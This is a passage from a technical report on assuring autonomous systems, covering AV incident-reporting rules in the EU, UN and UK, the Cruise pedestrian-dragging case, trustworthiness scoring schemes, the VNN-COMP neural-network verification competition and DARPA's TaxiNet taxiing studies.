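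The reporting rules come closer than the American order to requiring manufacturers to report those gaps. Manufacturers must notify authorities without delay of collisions that cause injury, airbag deployment or substantial damage. They have a month to report other problems that need a remedy, such as driving outside the operational design domain or failing to come to a safe stop. They must also submit a yearly report that gives rates per hour or kilometre and covers newly identified scenarios. This report must demonstrate that the service record is consistent with the performance assessed before release, so manufacturers have to compare their predictions with what happened.

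The rules are weaker on early warning. A manufacturer must file a one-month report on a new scenario only if it has modified the system to deal with a significant safety problem. A manufacturer that has found such a problem but has no fix may be able to wait for the yearly report, even though a warning would be most useful before the fix. Approval authorities, market surveillance authorities and the Commission see the reports, but the reporting rules don't require anyone to publish them.

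The EU still limits most fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that limit with automated valet parking, for which it adds specific safety tests. It also requires manufacturers to secure good safety management from every organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the system, not only from suppliers.

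### The UN regulation and Britain's safety principles

The draft UN Regulation No. 185 on driverless systems would bring a similar approach to more countries. According to the United Nations, it can still be stopped if more than one-fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that depend more on safety management, a safety case and in-service reports than on strict tests with pass marks. According to UN News (2026), the safety management system must also be audited and cover the driving system's whole life cycle.

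The regulation's reporting annex also has gaps. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises changes to its wording that the engineering body SAE proposed in April 2026. SAE argued that a manufacturer has to report a car's failure to reach a safe stopped state, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic on the way to the stop. A manufacturer might therefore not have to report a car that stopped in a live freeway lane. Another SAE proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. That would spare authorities many trivial reports, but manufacturers know least about the frequency of the rarest problems.

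A parallel UN text is meant for countries with other approval systems, including the United States. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), each country would have to implement it through its own regulatory process.

Britain will combine international approval with its own authorisation. To be authorised under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally in specified locations and circumstances. Ministers cannot authorise one until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government published ten draft principles in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

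The draft principles in the UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) require cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They describe this standard through behaviour and set no numerical target, because early fleets will be too small to show statistically whether they have met one. Describing behaviour makes some gaps easier to name. The first principle includes obeying temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and the eighth includes responding to instructions from the emergency services, so both of Waymo's November 2026 recalls would correspond to a principle. But "careful and competent" is open to interpretation. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, takes it to mean a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

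British ministers will be able to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, even if there was no crash. They can also demand documents and interviews. UK Parliament made it an offence to withhold safety information or give false safety information. Senior managers can be liable, and the offence is aggravated when death or serious injury occurs. The public will get a register of authorisations and a regular report on how the whole fleet performs. The detailed rules on what companies must report are still to come.

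| | Outcomes | Safety case | Audit of safety management | Newly found hazards | Who sees the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal order** | Individual crashes | No | No | Only if there is a crash | NHTSA, and the public except for withheld fields |
| **EU** | Serious events at once, rates yearly | Yes, under the name "safety concept" | Yes | Yearly, or within a month of a significant fix | Authorities and the Commission |
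| **UN No. 185** (not in force) | Reports from service | Yes | Yes | Performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk | Approval authorities |
| **Britain** (no authorisations yet) | Yearly assessment of the fleet | Through UN approval | Through UN approval | Details to come | Ministers, with a public register and yearly report |

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

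The federal order at the time required a report within a day and an update on the tenth day. Cruise's first report described the collision, but neither it nor the update mentioned the dragging. By leaving out what happened after the car first stopped, the reports described only a crash that a human driver had caused and omitted the evidence that Cruise's software could misjudge a collision and make the injuries worse.

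California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Staff had planned to rely on a video to show it, but connection problems interrupted the video and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation and paid a further $500,000.

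The missing fact belonged in the narrative, which the company has to write itself because no checklist can supply it. If the form had required the company to name the safety claim that the event called into question, the fact would have been harder to omit, because somebody would have had to consider what the car did after the first stop.

### What a public gap report could contain

The example below shows what such a form might look like for the Cruise crash. It combines the useful parts of the existing rules, and no regulator has adopted it. The restriction, test numbers and review date are invented.

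| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | After a collision, the car moves only if nobody is underneath or touching it |
| Evidence against it | The car misjudged a collision and pulled over with a pedestrian underneath |
| Operating conditions | Any street where people may be on foot; all cars with the current software |
| Interim restriction | After any contact, the car stays where it is until a person has checked the scene |
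| Evidence still missing | 300 varied track tests with dummies in which the car never moves off wrongly |
| Review | In six weeks, or immediately after another such event |

The 300 tests would support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent in collisions like those tested. Before the company lifted the restriction, a reader could object that 1 per cent is too high or that the dummies were unrealistic. The public had no comparable test before Waymo's cars returned to freeways with new software in the summer of 2026. If Waymo had published in advance how many closures the new software had to handle correctly, outsiders could have judged whether it was ready.

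These reports would be much shorter than a company's internal gap register, which may contain hundreds of minor or speculative entries. It would be sensible to require developers to report any gap that undermines a claim about public safety while vehicles are in use, whether or not there has been a crash. Regulators should not publish a ranking of companies by the number of gaps they report, because companies could manipulate that number as easily as the number of entries in an internal register.

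### Should companies have to publish their gaps?

A detailed list of weaknesses could help attackers, although they can find some weaknesses without one. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on the cars' bonnets, without needing a report to discover the method, but a report could suggest more harmful ones. Software companies handle a similar problem by telling the affected parties first and publishing once a protection is in place. Developers could likewise delay a gap report until the interim restriction is in place, and describe the affected conditions without explaining how to trigger the failure.

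Companies also want to protect trade secrets, since a rival could learn something from a system's limits or from gaps in its developer's evidence. Trade secrecy justifies withholding source code, sensor designs and perhaps detailed test results, but it is a weak reason to hide where a car cannot drive safely. NHTSA does not treat most of its crash form as confidential, because police records and its own databases already make that kind of information widely available. British authorisations will have to specify where and in what circumstances a vehicle can drive itself, so operators there may struggle to argue that these limits are secret.

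The most serious worry about publication is that a diligent company that reports more gaps than its rivals may face bad headlines and lawsuits. The disengagement reports support this worry, because they made caution look like failure. Aviation deals with part of the problem through confidential reporting schemes, which remove names before publishing what pilots and controllers disclose. That would work less well for robotaxis, because there are so few operators that readers could often guess which one a report described.

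Secrecy doesn't guarantee candour either. Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account in private meetings, even though officials could have discussed the crash there without publishing anything. It would be better to make the reports compulsory for everyone and penalise omitting a gap more heavily than the gap itself, as Britain's offences for withholding information could do. The regulator could receive the full report at once, and the public could receive a shorter version as soon as the restriction takes effect. Any company that wanted to delay publication further would have to say which passage was dangerous to publish and when that danger would end.

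## Can trustworthiness be scored so that systems can be compared?

Counting reported gaps is a bad way to rank companies, but buyers still have to choose between products. A hospital that wants a robot to carry medicines between wards may be choosing between two, each with a thick file of evidence. Turning each file into a score would help, and several groups have proposed ways to do so. Their proposals cover more than safety, because a robot that never hits anyone is still a poor choice if it keeps breaking down, leaks patients' names or confuses the nurses.

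### Trust and trustworthiness

Researchers can measure how much people trust a machine by using questionnaires or watching how readily people rely on it. Whether the machine is trustworthy depends on whether it has the properties that would justify relying on it. Nurses might like a robot with poor brakes because it looks friendly and refuse to use a well-tested one because it beeps at them, so a survey of users can't replace an assessment of the robot.

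*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 60 papers and standards to find out which properties people mean by "trustworthiness". It sorts these properties into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, "regulatability" and ethics. Safety has no category of its own, although failures of reliability, robustness or security could all hurt someone. The categories run roughly from objective to subjective. Assessors can count breakdowns, but they may need polls and user feedback to judge fairness or cooperation.

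### From eight categories to three stars

Chance and colleagues outline a six-stage assessment. Stakeholders such as regulators, developers and users first choose the qualities that matter for the application and rate how serious a failure of each would be. For example, a poorly coordinated robot vacuum cleaner may bump into chair legs, but a large care robot with the same fault could break someone's hip. Assessors then pick a standard and a metric for each quality, gather evidence, and compare the results with minimum levels. Where the risk is high, they need agreement between independent methods, such as formal proof and testing. A system that falls short goes back for more work, and one that passes may still need monitoring in service.

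The results appear on a radar chart, which has one axis for each quality and a dashed line marking the minimum. In an invented example, a swarm of robots exceeds the minimum for task performance but falls short on idle rate because it has too many robots for the work. The operator can see from the chart that the swarm should be smaller, whereas an average would show only a slightly disappointing overall result.

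For the general public, Chance and colleagues suggest a star rating. A system gets one star for evidence from a single method that meets the minimum for low-risk uses, and three for full compliance backed by at least two diverse methods. The stars depend on the strength of the evidence as well as on how well the system performs. A one-star vacuum cleaner may have all the assurance it needs when a two-star surgical robot does not, but shoppers used to hotel stars could easily assume the reverse. Chance and colleagues proposed the whole process but did not use it to score a real system.

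### Two robots and three rules

Suppose the hospital's assessors score the two delivery robots out of 10 on four attributes.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 | 10 |
| Security | 6 | 2 |
| Reliability | 8 | 8 |
| Usability | 7 | 7 |
| **Average** | **7.0** | 6.75 |
| **Weighted average** (safety 40%, the rest 20% each) | 7.0 | **7.4** |
| **Lowest score** | **6** | 2 |

Robot A wins on the plain average and on the lowest score, but Robot B wins on the weighted average. If the other three attributes share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once safety counts for more than about 31 per cent. It would be hard to prove that safety should count for 35 per cent rather than 30, and a supplier who already knew the scores could argue for whichever suited its product.

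The weighted average can also hide a flaw that the hospital urgently needs to know about. Suppose Robot B scores 2 for security because anyone on the guest wifi can take over the steering. No amount of safety in normal use makes up for that. If the testers awarded the 10 for safety with no attacker present, the flaw undermines that score too. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) warns against treating the dimensions of trustworthiness as independent checkboxes. Averaging goes further, because it lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another.

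Ranking by the lowest score avoids this but discards too much information. A robot with four scores of 3 would rank above one with a 2 and three 10s. A 2 for usability, which might mean an irritating menu, would also count as much as a 2 for security.

Setting a separate minimum for each quality works better. If the hospital requires 7 for safety, 6 for security, 7 for reliability and 5 for usability, Robot A passes and Robot B fails, and B's supplier knows what to fix. The minimums still have to be set carefully, because qualities can conflict. Chance and colleagues describe a self-driving car in a crowded market square, where the safest speed is zero but the car has to edge towards people to get anywhere. A regulator that set very high minimums for both safety and progress might rule out every possible car.

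### Maturity and readiness levels

A scale of levels is another way to get a single number. NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in actual missions. A delivery robot at level 9 has worked in real hospitals, but the level doesn't show how often it failed there or whether anyone has a sound argument that it is safe. Maturity models apply the same idea to organisations. The Capability Maturity Model, which set the pattern in software engineering, has five levels, from chaotic to continuously improving.

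Jan Bosch and Helena Holmström Olsson, who study software engineering, had published a five-level ladder for the adoption of AI. They abandoned it after they and two colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, banking and aviation. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ladder with a "health check" for organisations that use generative AI to build software. The health check has eight dimensions with five levels each, including how much authority AI agents have, how the organisation checks their work, and whether staff are keeping the skills they need to supervise the agents.

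Bosch and colleagues refuse to add up the levels or to treat a higher level as better. A safety-critical company may need level 5 for its checks and only level 2 for the authority it gives to AI, while a start-up might reasonably choose level 1 for checks and level 4 for authority. The same level can also mean different things. A developer of driver-assistance software and a supplier of airline crew-planning software both came out at level 3 for checks. The driver-assistance developer is aiming for 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and is well short of what it needs, while the crew-planning supplier can watch how its plans turn out and correct the bad ones.

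Their main hypothesis is that an organisation takes on excessive risk when it gives AI more authority than it can check, and wastes effort when it checks far more than its use of AI warrants. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested whether organisations with such a mismatch have more incidents. Some of the levels are partly guesswork, since none of the 18 practitioners described an organisation at the top level for authority, traceability or human oversight. The model leaves out fairness, which the practitioners did not raise as a main concern. It also assesses the organisation rather than the systems it builds, so an organisation with a good result could still ship a bad robot.

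### INSYTE and the difficulty of assurance

Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, rate the system itself, from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions:

| Category | What assessors rate |
|---|---|
| Design | How little of the behaviour engineers wrote as explicit rules; how well the system adapts to uncertainty and change |
| Functions | How many kinds of task it performs; how complex they are |
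| Environment | How varied its surroundings are; how fast and how much they change |
| Independence | How rarely people have to intervene; how rarely they have to watch |

A high level often means that assurance will be difficult, because there are fewer written requirements to check against, more conditions to test, or fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. It does not mean that the system is better. Combinations of levels also matter. One person who tried the framework pointed out that it could reveal when a rigidly specified system is about to be deployed in a very dynamic environment.

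Eight dimensions with six levels each allow about 1.7 million patterns but only 41 totals. A drone doing a simple task in gusty wind could have the same total as a surgical robot doing an intricate task in a calm operating theatre, although their developers would need quite different evidence. Porter and colleagues suggest that regulators and insurers could one day calculate a global risk score from the patterns. That score would also have to include the severity of harm, which is not among the eight dimensions, because a film-recommendation agent could reach level 5 on most of them without being able to injure anyone.

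Sixteen people tested INSYTE in two rounds, with each person applying it to an AI system such as a robotaxi, a medical robot or an air traffic control tool. Fifteen thought it could be useful in their work. Only four of the seven people in the first round found the process acceptably easy, but all nine in the second round did, after Porter and colleagues had clarified the descriptions. The trial did not measure whether two people would give the same system the same levels.

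When people assign scores by judgement, disagreements between assessors can change how systems compare. In the hospital example, if a second assessor gave Robot A a 5 for security instead of a 6, the two robots would tie on the plain average. Aiken and Dunn (2021) examined this kind of inconsistency in *Classifying AI Systems*, a survey experiment by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which collected more than 1,800 classifications of AI systems. The best frameworks produced more than twice the share of consistent and accurate answers that the worst did, and people did better with a summary of the criteria in front of them. A scoring scheme should pass a test like this before anyone uses it to rank products.

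### Why buyers want one rating

Profiles are informative, but a purchasing manager comparing twenty products may not read twenty radar charts. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have less incentive to build trustworthy systems when buyers lack a readable signal of trustworthiness. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on testing can't charge more if its rivals make the same claims without the spending. Voluntary disclosure may not help, because it can leave a careful company worse off than one that discloses nothing, as published gap reports can.

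Some investors seem to want help judging trustworthiness. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27 per cent thought they had in-house expertise in responsible AI.

The proposed remedy is independent certification with standardised results, so that buyers and governments can rank systems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing governance instruments, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels, and rated only the Swiss Digital Trust Label as strong at giving the market a usable signal. They hope certification could spread like SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customer data that became nearly compulsory once large customers started asking for it.

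Their other model, the LEED rating for green buildings, is riskier to copy. LEED gives partial credit across energy, water, materials and other areas, so a building can earn a certificate without doing well in all of them. This makes sense for buildings, where saving more energy can offset using more water, but the same approach could certify Robot B. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want a minimum standard for risk, which would prevent this if it applied to each attribute separately. But they worry, with some reason, that companies treat minimum standards as targets and stop improving once they meet them.

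A tiered certificate could deal with both problems. To reach a tier, a system would have to meet that tier's minimum on *every* attribute, and the certifier would publish the full profile next to the result. Robot A might get a bronze certificate and a list of what it needs for silver, while Robot B would get no certificate until its maker secured the steering. The purchasing manager would have one word to go by, and the hospital's engineers could look up the reasons. Nobody would have to decide how much safety is worth a point of security. Much the same difficulty led Waymo to refuse a single total for its release criteria.

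Certification along these lines is still mostly an idea. Papakonstantinou and colleagues did not try theirs on any system. The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) got further, with an early trial on two real AI systems and interviews with experts. In June 2026, Connecticut passed a law that sets up a pilot programme for independent bodies to verify AI systems. Companies can already sort their own AI agents into risk tiers with the twelve-part rubric in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a profile for agents in that industry.

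### A drone and a surgical robot

Comparison is harder across industries, where the same label can mean different things. Porter and colleagues point out that a Level 3 car relies on a human to take over when necessary, while a Level 3 ship, on one maritime scale, does not. Labels can also be unclear within a single field. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) describes an earlier test of ten autonomy scales on six uncrewed aircraft. Only four scales could classify all six aircraft, and only one did so unambiguously.

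Gyagenda and Roth instead score each system against the requirements of its own task. For every capability, they divide the permitted variance of the error by the actual variance, and the permitted response time by the actual response time. They combine the margins into an overall degree of autonomy only if every ratio is at least 1. In their example, two invented cars need seven capabilities, and a car that only just met every requirement would score 7. The first car scores 27.5 on motorways and the second 23.5. The second car also passes in built-up areas, but the first fails there because its position along the road can be out by a metre and the requirement allows only 29 centimetres.

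Gyagenda and Roth check requirements before margins, which is a good design, but their formula for object detection has a flaw. It uses the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right, so a detector that is right 98 per cent of the time gets the same value as one that is right 2 per cent of the time. Their scores also don't show how much evidence supports each figure, because they measure performance.

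The ratio of supported to required failure rate, which measures shortfalls in testing, does take evidence into account. Suppose a drone that inspects solar farms may lose control on at most one flight in 1,000, and its test record supports a rate of one in 2,000. Its ratio is 0.5, so it exceeds its requirement. A surgical robot may make a harmful error in at most one operation in 200,000, and its record supports one in 50,000. Its ratio is 4, so it falls short, even though its supported failure rate is 25 times lower than the drone's. An investor can use the ratios to judge which product is closer to being ready for its job, but they would mislead someone comparing how often the machines fail.

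The comparison also depends on how strict the requirements are. If the aviation regulator relaxed the drone's limit to one flight in 100, the ratio would fall to 0.05 without any change to the drone, and an industry with lax rules would look better assured than one with strict rules. Some qualities, such as transparency, rarely have a numerical requirement. Even when both ratios are 1, the two machines can impose very different risks. A patient may accept a fairly high risk from an operation that could save her life, but someone walking beneath a drone usually gets no benefit from the flight.

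## Can benchmarks show whether assurance methods are improving?

Researchers who develop assurance methods need to compare different methods on the same system, whereas a hospital choosing between two delivery robots needs to compare the robots. For example, an organiser could give two test teams a week each with the same pedestrian detector, which has 20 known weaknesses, and count how many each team finds.

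The mathematical verification of neural networks has gone further with benchmark comparisons than most branches of assurance. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has been held every year since 2020. The organisers give every tool the same networks and properties to check, and run the tools on cloud computers of equal cost.

### What a verification query asks

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. The property states a condition that the outputs must meet whenever the inputs meet a given condition. A tool can prove the property, produce a counterexample (an input that violates it), or stop without an answer.

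Suppose a tiny network steers an aircraft back to the centreline of a taxiway. Its input *x* is the aircraft's distance to the right of the line in metres, and its output *y* is the steering angle to the left in degrees:

*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, *x* − 1), *y* = *a* − *b*

The operation max(0, ·), called a ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. Many neural networks consist largely of weighted sums and ReLUs. The property to check is that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between 0 and 2.

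A tester could try a thousand values of *x* and still miss one between them. A verifier works with the whole range at once. Here *a* lies between 0 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between −1 and 2. This is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it pairs the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, and the two never occur together. The verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the range:

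| Range of *x* | Range of *a* | Range of *b* | Bounds on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The upper bound is now 1.5 or less in every row, which proves the property. A better verifier tracks each value as a formula instead of a range. When *x* is above 1, *a* = *x* and *b* = *x* − 1, so *y* is exactly 1 and the second split is unnecessary. The best tools in the competition combine formula-like bounds with splitting, and run on graphics processors. Each ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could in principle have 2³⁰⁰ cases. The competition therefore favours tools that need to examine fewer cases.

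### Points for right answers, and how anyone knows they are right

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, giving up earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers group related instances into benchmarks, scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the scaled scores.

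For most instances, the organisers don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another produces a valid counterexample, the first tool is wrong, but if every tool reports a proof, a shared mistake goes unnoticed.

This rule affected the 2025 results. Some counterexamples broke the property on the computer that found them but not on the organisers' computer, because the two rounded numbers differently. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two sets of scores, one without a tolerance and one with a tolerance of a millionth. SobolBox, a tool that infers its "proofs" from samples, had 55 wrong answers without the tolerance and 437 with it, and two other tools swapped places in the ranking.

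Problems with known answers are a better check. One VNN-COMP benchmark converts 100 logic formulas into networks, half with a solution and half without. Another plants counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies the idea to program code, with 912 snippets already known to be safe or unsafe. Even so, wrong answers can have causes other than bad mathematics. The newcomer Agate had 955 wrong answers in 2026, and its author reports that a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples.

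### Three years of results

The tool α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won the three latest contests. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report the first of these wins in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

| Edition | Benchmarks in the main track | Instances the winner solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | 2,285 |
| 2025 | 16 | 2,575 |
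| 2026 | 24 | 3,164 |

The winner solved 94 per cent of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 track. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because 1,080 of the instances come from a single sentence-classification benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) each. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that its author entered as a baseline, solved 46 per cent.

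The rising counts don't measure progress either, because the problems change every year. Participants vote on which benchmarks to include, and the number of benchmarks doubled between 2024 and 2026. All three reports list scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year as an idea for the future.

Running an unchanged tool every year would be another way to get a fixed baseline. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of the tool NeuralSAT, which solved 95 per cent as many instances as the winner in 2025 and 83 per cent as many in 2026. If that listing is accurate, the winner's lead over an unchanged tool grew. The winner could have improved generally or suited the new problems better.

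The best evidence of progress comes from an old benchmark, ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked its ten properties, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each. Faster hardware explains part of the change. In a related contest for networks that control a moving system, the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) found that tools from earlier years had become up to ten times faster.

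### How far these networks are from a working camera system

Network size is no longer the most obvious limit. The largest network in the 2026 contest has 138 million parameters, and teams voted it into the main track after it was in the optional track in 2025. But it dates from the 2022 edition and is used in only 18 instances, some of which allow just one pixel to change.

The properties are much further from what a safety case needs. In one image-recognition benchmark, each colour value may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Another covers a camera that moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 of a degree. A vehicle's camera moves more than that whenever the engine is running. The object-detection benchmark uses a cut-down version of the vision network YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels. A full-HD video frame has about 770 times as many pixels.

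Networks that are easier to verify can also be less accurate. One of the 2026 benchmarks includes a classifier trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255. It labels 57 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label stable for 35 per cent. A developer would be unlikely to use such an inaccurate network in a car, however many of the proofs succeeded.

Each of these proofs covers only images close to a particular image, and nobody can list all the images that matter. Bloomfield and colleagues identified this weakness in pointwise robustness. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the term "properties" instead of "specifications". The choice is sensible because a proof that small changes don't alter a label doesn't show that the label was right.

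### The targets that DARPA set

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, tried to measure assurance methods more broadly. Its Assured Autonomy programme, scheduled for 2018 to 2022, aimed at what the programme page calls continual assurance, which engineers update as the system and its surroundings change. Some teams worked on design and proof tools, others on monitors, and others on assurance cases that a computer can re-evaluate during operation. Another group supplied vehicles for trying out the tools.

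The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, set out targets in a briefing for bidders (2017):

| Measure | At the start | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that design tools can handle | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Extra computing load from monitors | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
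| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |

A dimension here is a quantity that describes the system's state, such as position or speed. Neema gave the numbers as examples and asked bidders to propose their own.

These measures are unusual because they assess the methods themselves. The last is the most ambitious, because a thousandth of the original trials is only 10 to 100. By the basic formula for a clean record, 100 trials without a failure support a failure rate of about 3 per cent, while 100,000 support a rate of one in 33,000. Proofs, simulation and monitoring would have to supply the remaining evidence. An evaluator would also have to decide when a system had reached the same assurance with fewer trials, which the target doesn't define.

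DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes demonstrations from the programme's first phase. A small aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and steered round it, and stopped when somebody obscured its camera. HRL Laboratories used computer-checked proofs about the learned components of a military off-road vehicle, and a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from its mathematical model. A third group worked on an undersea vehicle that inspects structures on the seabed. The account gives no figures for any of the four measures, so a reader can't tell whether the teams met the phase 1 targets.

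### One taxiing aircraft, many tests

The programme's most useful legacy may be a shared test problem, TaxiNet. In this experimental system, supplied by Boeing, a neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft.

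In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures in the taxiing system using VerifAI, a toolkit that varies the conditions in a flight simulator. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there until the end of the 30-second run. It did this in only 55 per cent of about 4,000 random runs, and left the runway in 9 per cent.

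The team then looked for causes. Performance was poor in the early morning and where another runway crossed. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, despite good light. Comparing images suggested that the aircraft's own shadow was the cause, and when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. They also reran the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. Every run succeeded, so the fault was in the network, not the controller.

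Boeing at first withheld the training images, which made this a good test of the method because the Berkeley team could not know where the training data had gaps. The published percentages come from a second round, after Boeing had disclosed the details and Berkeley had trained its own copy of TaxiNet, but the researchers report that both rounds had the same main findings. But there was no complete list of TaxiNet's weaknesses, so nobody can say what share of them VerifAI found.

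Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 83 per cent and cut departures from the runway to 0.6 per cent in the best version. That is a fifteenfold reduction in departures, but an aircraft that leaves the runway in one of every 170 half-minute runs is far from ready for passengers. The new version still failed at the runway crossing, so the team added training images of that area.

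Later researchers wanted guarantees as well as examples of failure. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, worked on a similar taxiing problem with a smaller network. They trained a second network to generate runway images from four numbers, which avoided having to specify every possible image. Two of the numbers give the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller makes a single network with four inputs that is small enough to verify, and a version of it is now a VNN-COMP benchmark. The proof covers every image the generator can produce but no others, so it provides no assurance about shadows if the generator never draws them.

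Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network, TaxiNet, with a table of error rates from 11,108 labelled images. When the aircraft's heading was in the band labelled zero, TaxiNet correctly identified the band in 4,748 of 7,035 images (67.5 per cent). Software then used the table to calculate the probability that a series of errors would take the aircraft off the taxiway. The team also added a check that rejects doubtful images, and 82 per cent of the images passed. The calculation assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly relaxes the second assumption by using separate tables for bright and dark conditions.

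After six years of work on one problem, it ought to be possible to draw a graph of progress. The versions are too different for that:

| Work | Images | Limit on distance from the centreline |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, 2020 | Simulated runway in varied weather and light | 1.5 metres |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2023 | 360 × 200 pixels, reduced to a table of error rates | 8 metres |
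| *GUARDIAN*, 2026 | 8 × 16 pixels | 10 metres |

*GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a filter that kept an aircraft on the runway while an attacker altered its camera images. Those images have 128 pixels, compared with 72,000 in Păsăreanu and colleagues' work. The small format goes back at least to *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), which used a small network partly because a verifier could check it faster. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses full-colour images but reduces the aircraft's situation to 15 possible states. Each simplification is reasonable for its study, but together they mean that a method that succeeds on a later version of the task has not necessarily outperformed an earlier method.

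### Measuring the rest of assurance

Most of an assurance case consists of something other than theorems about a network, and the methods people use to build and review the case could also be measured.

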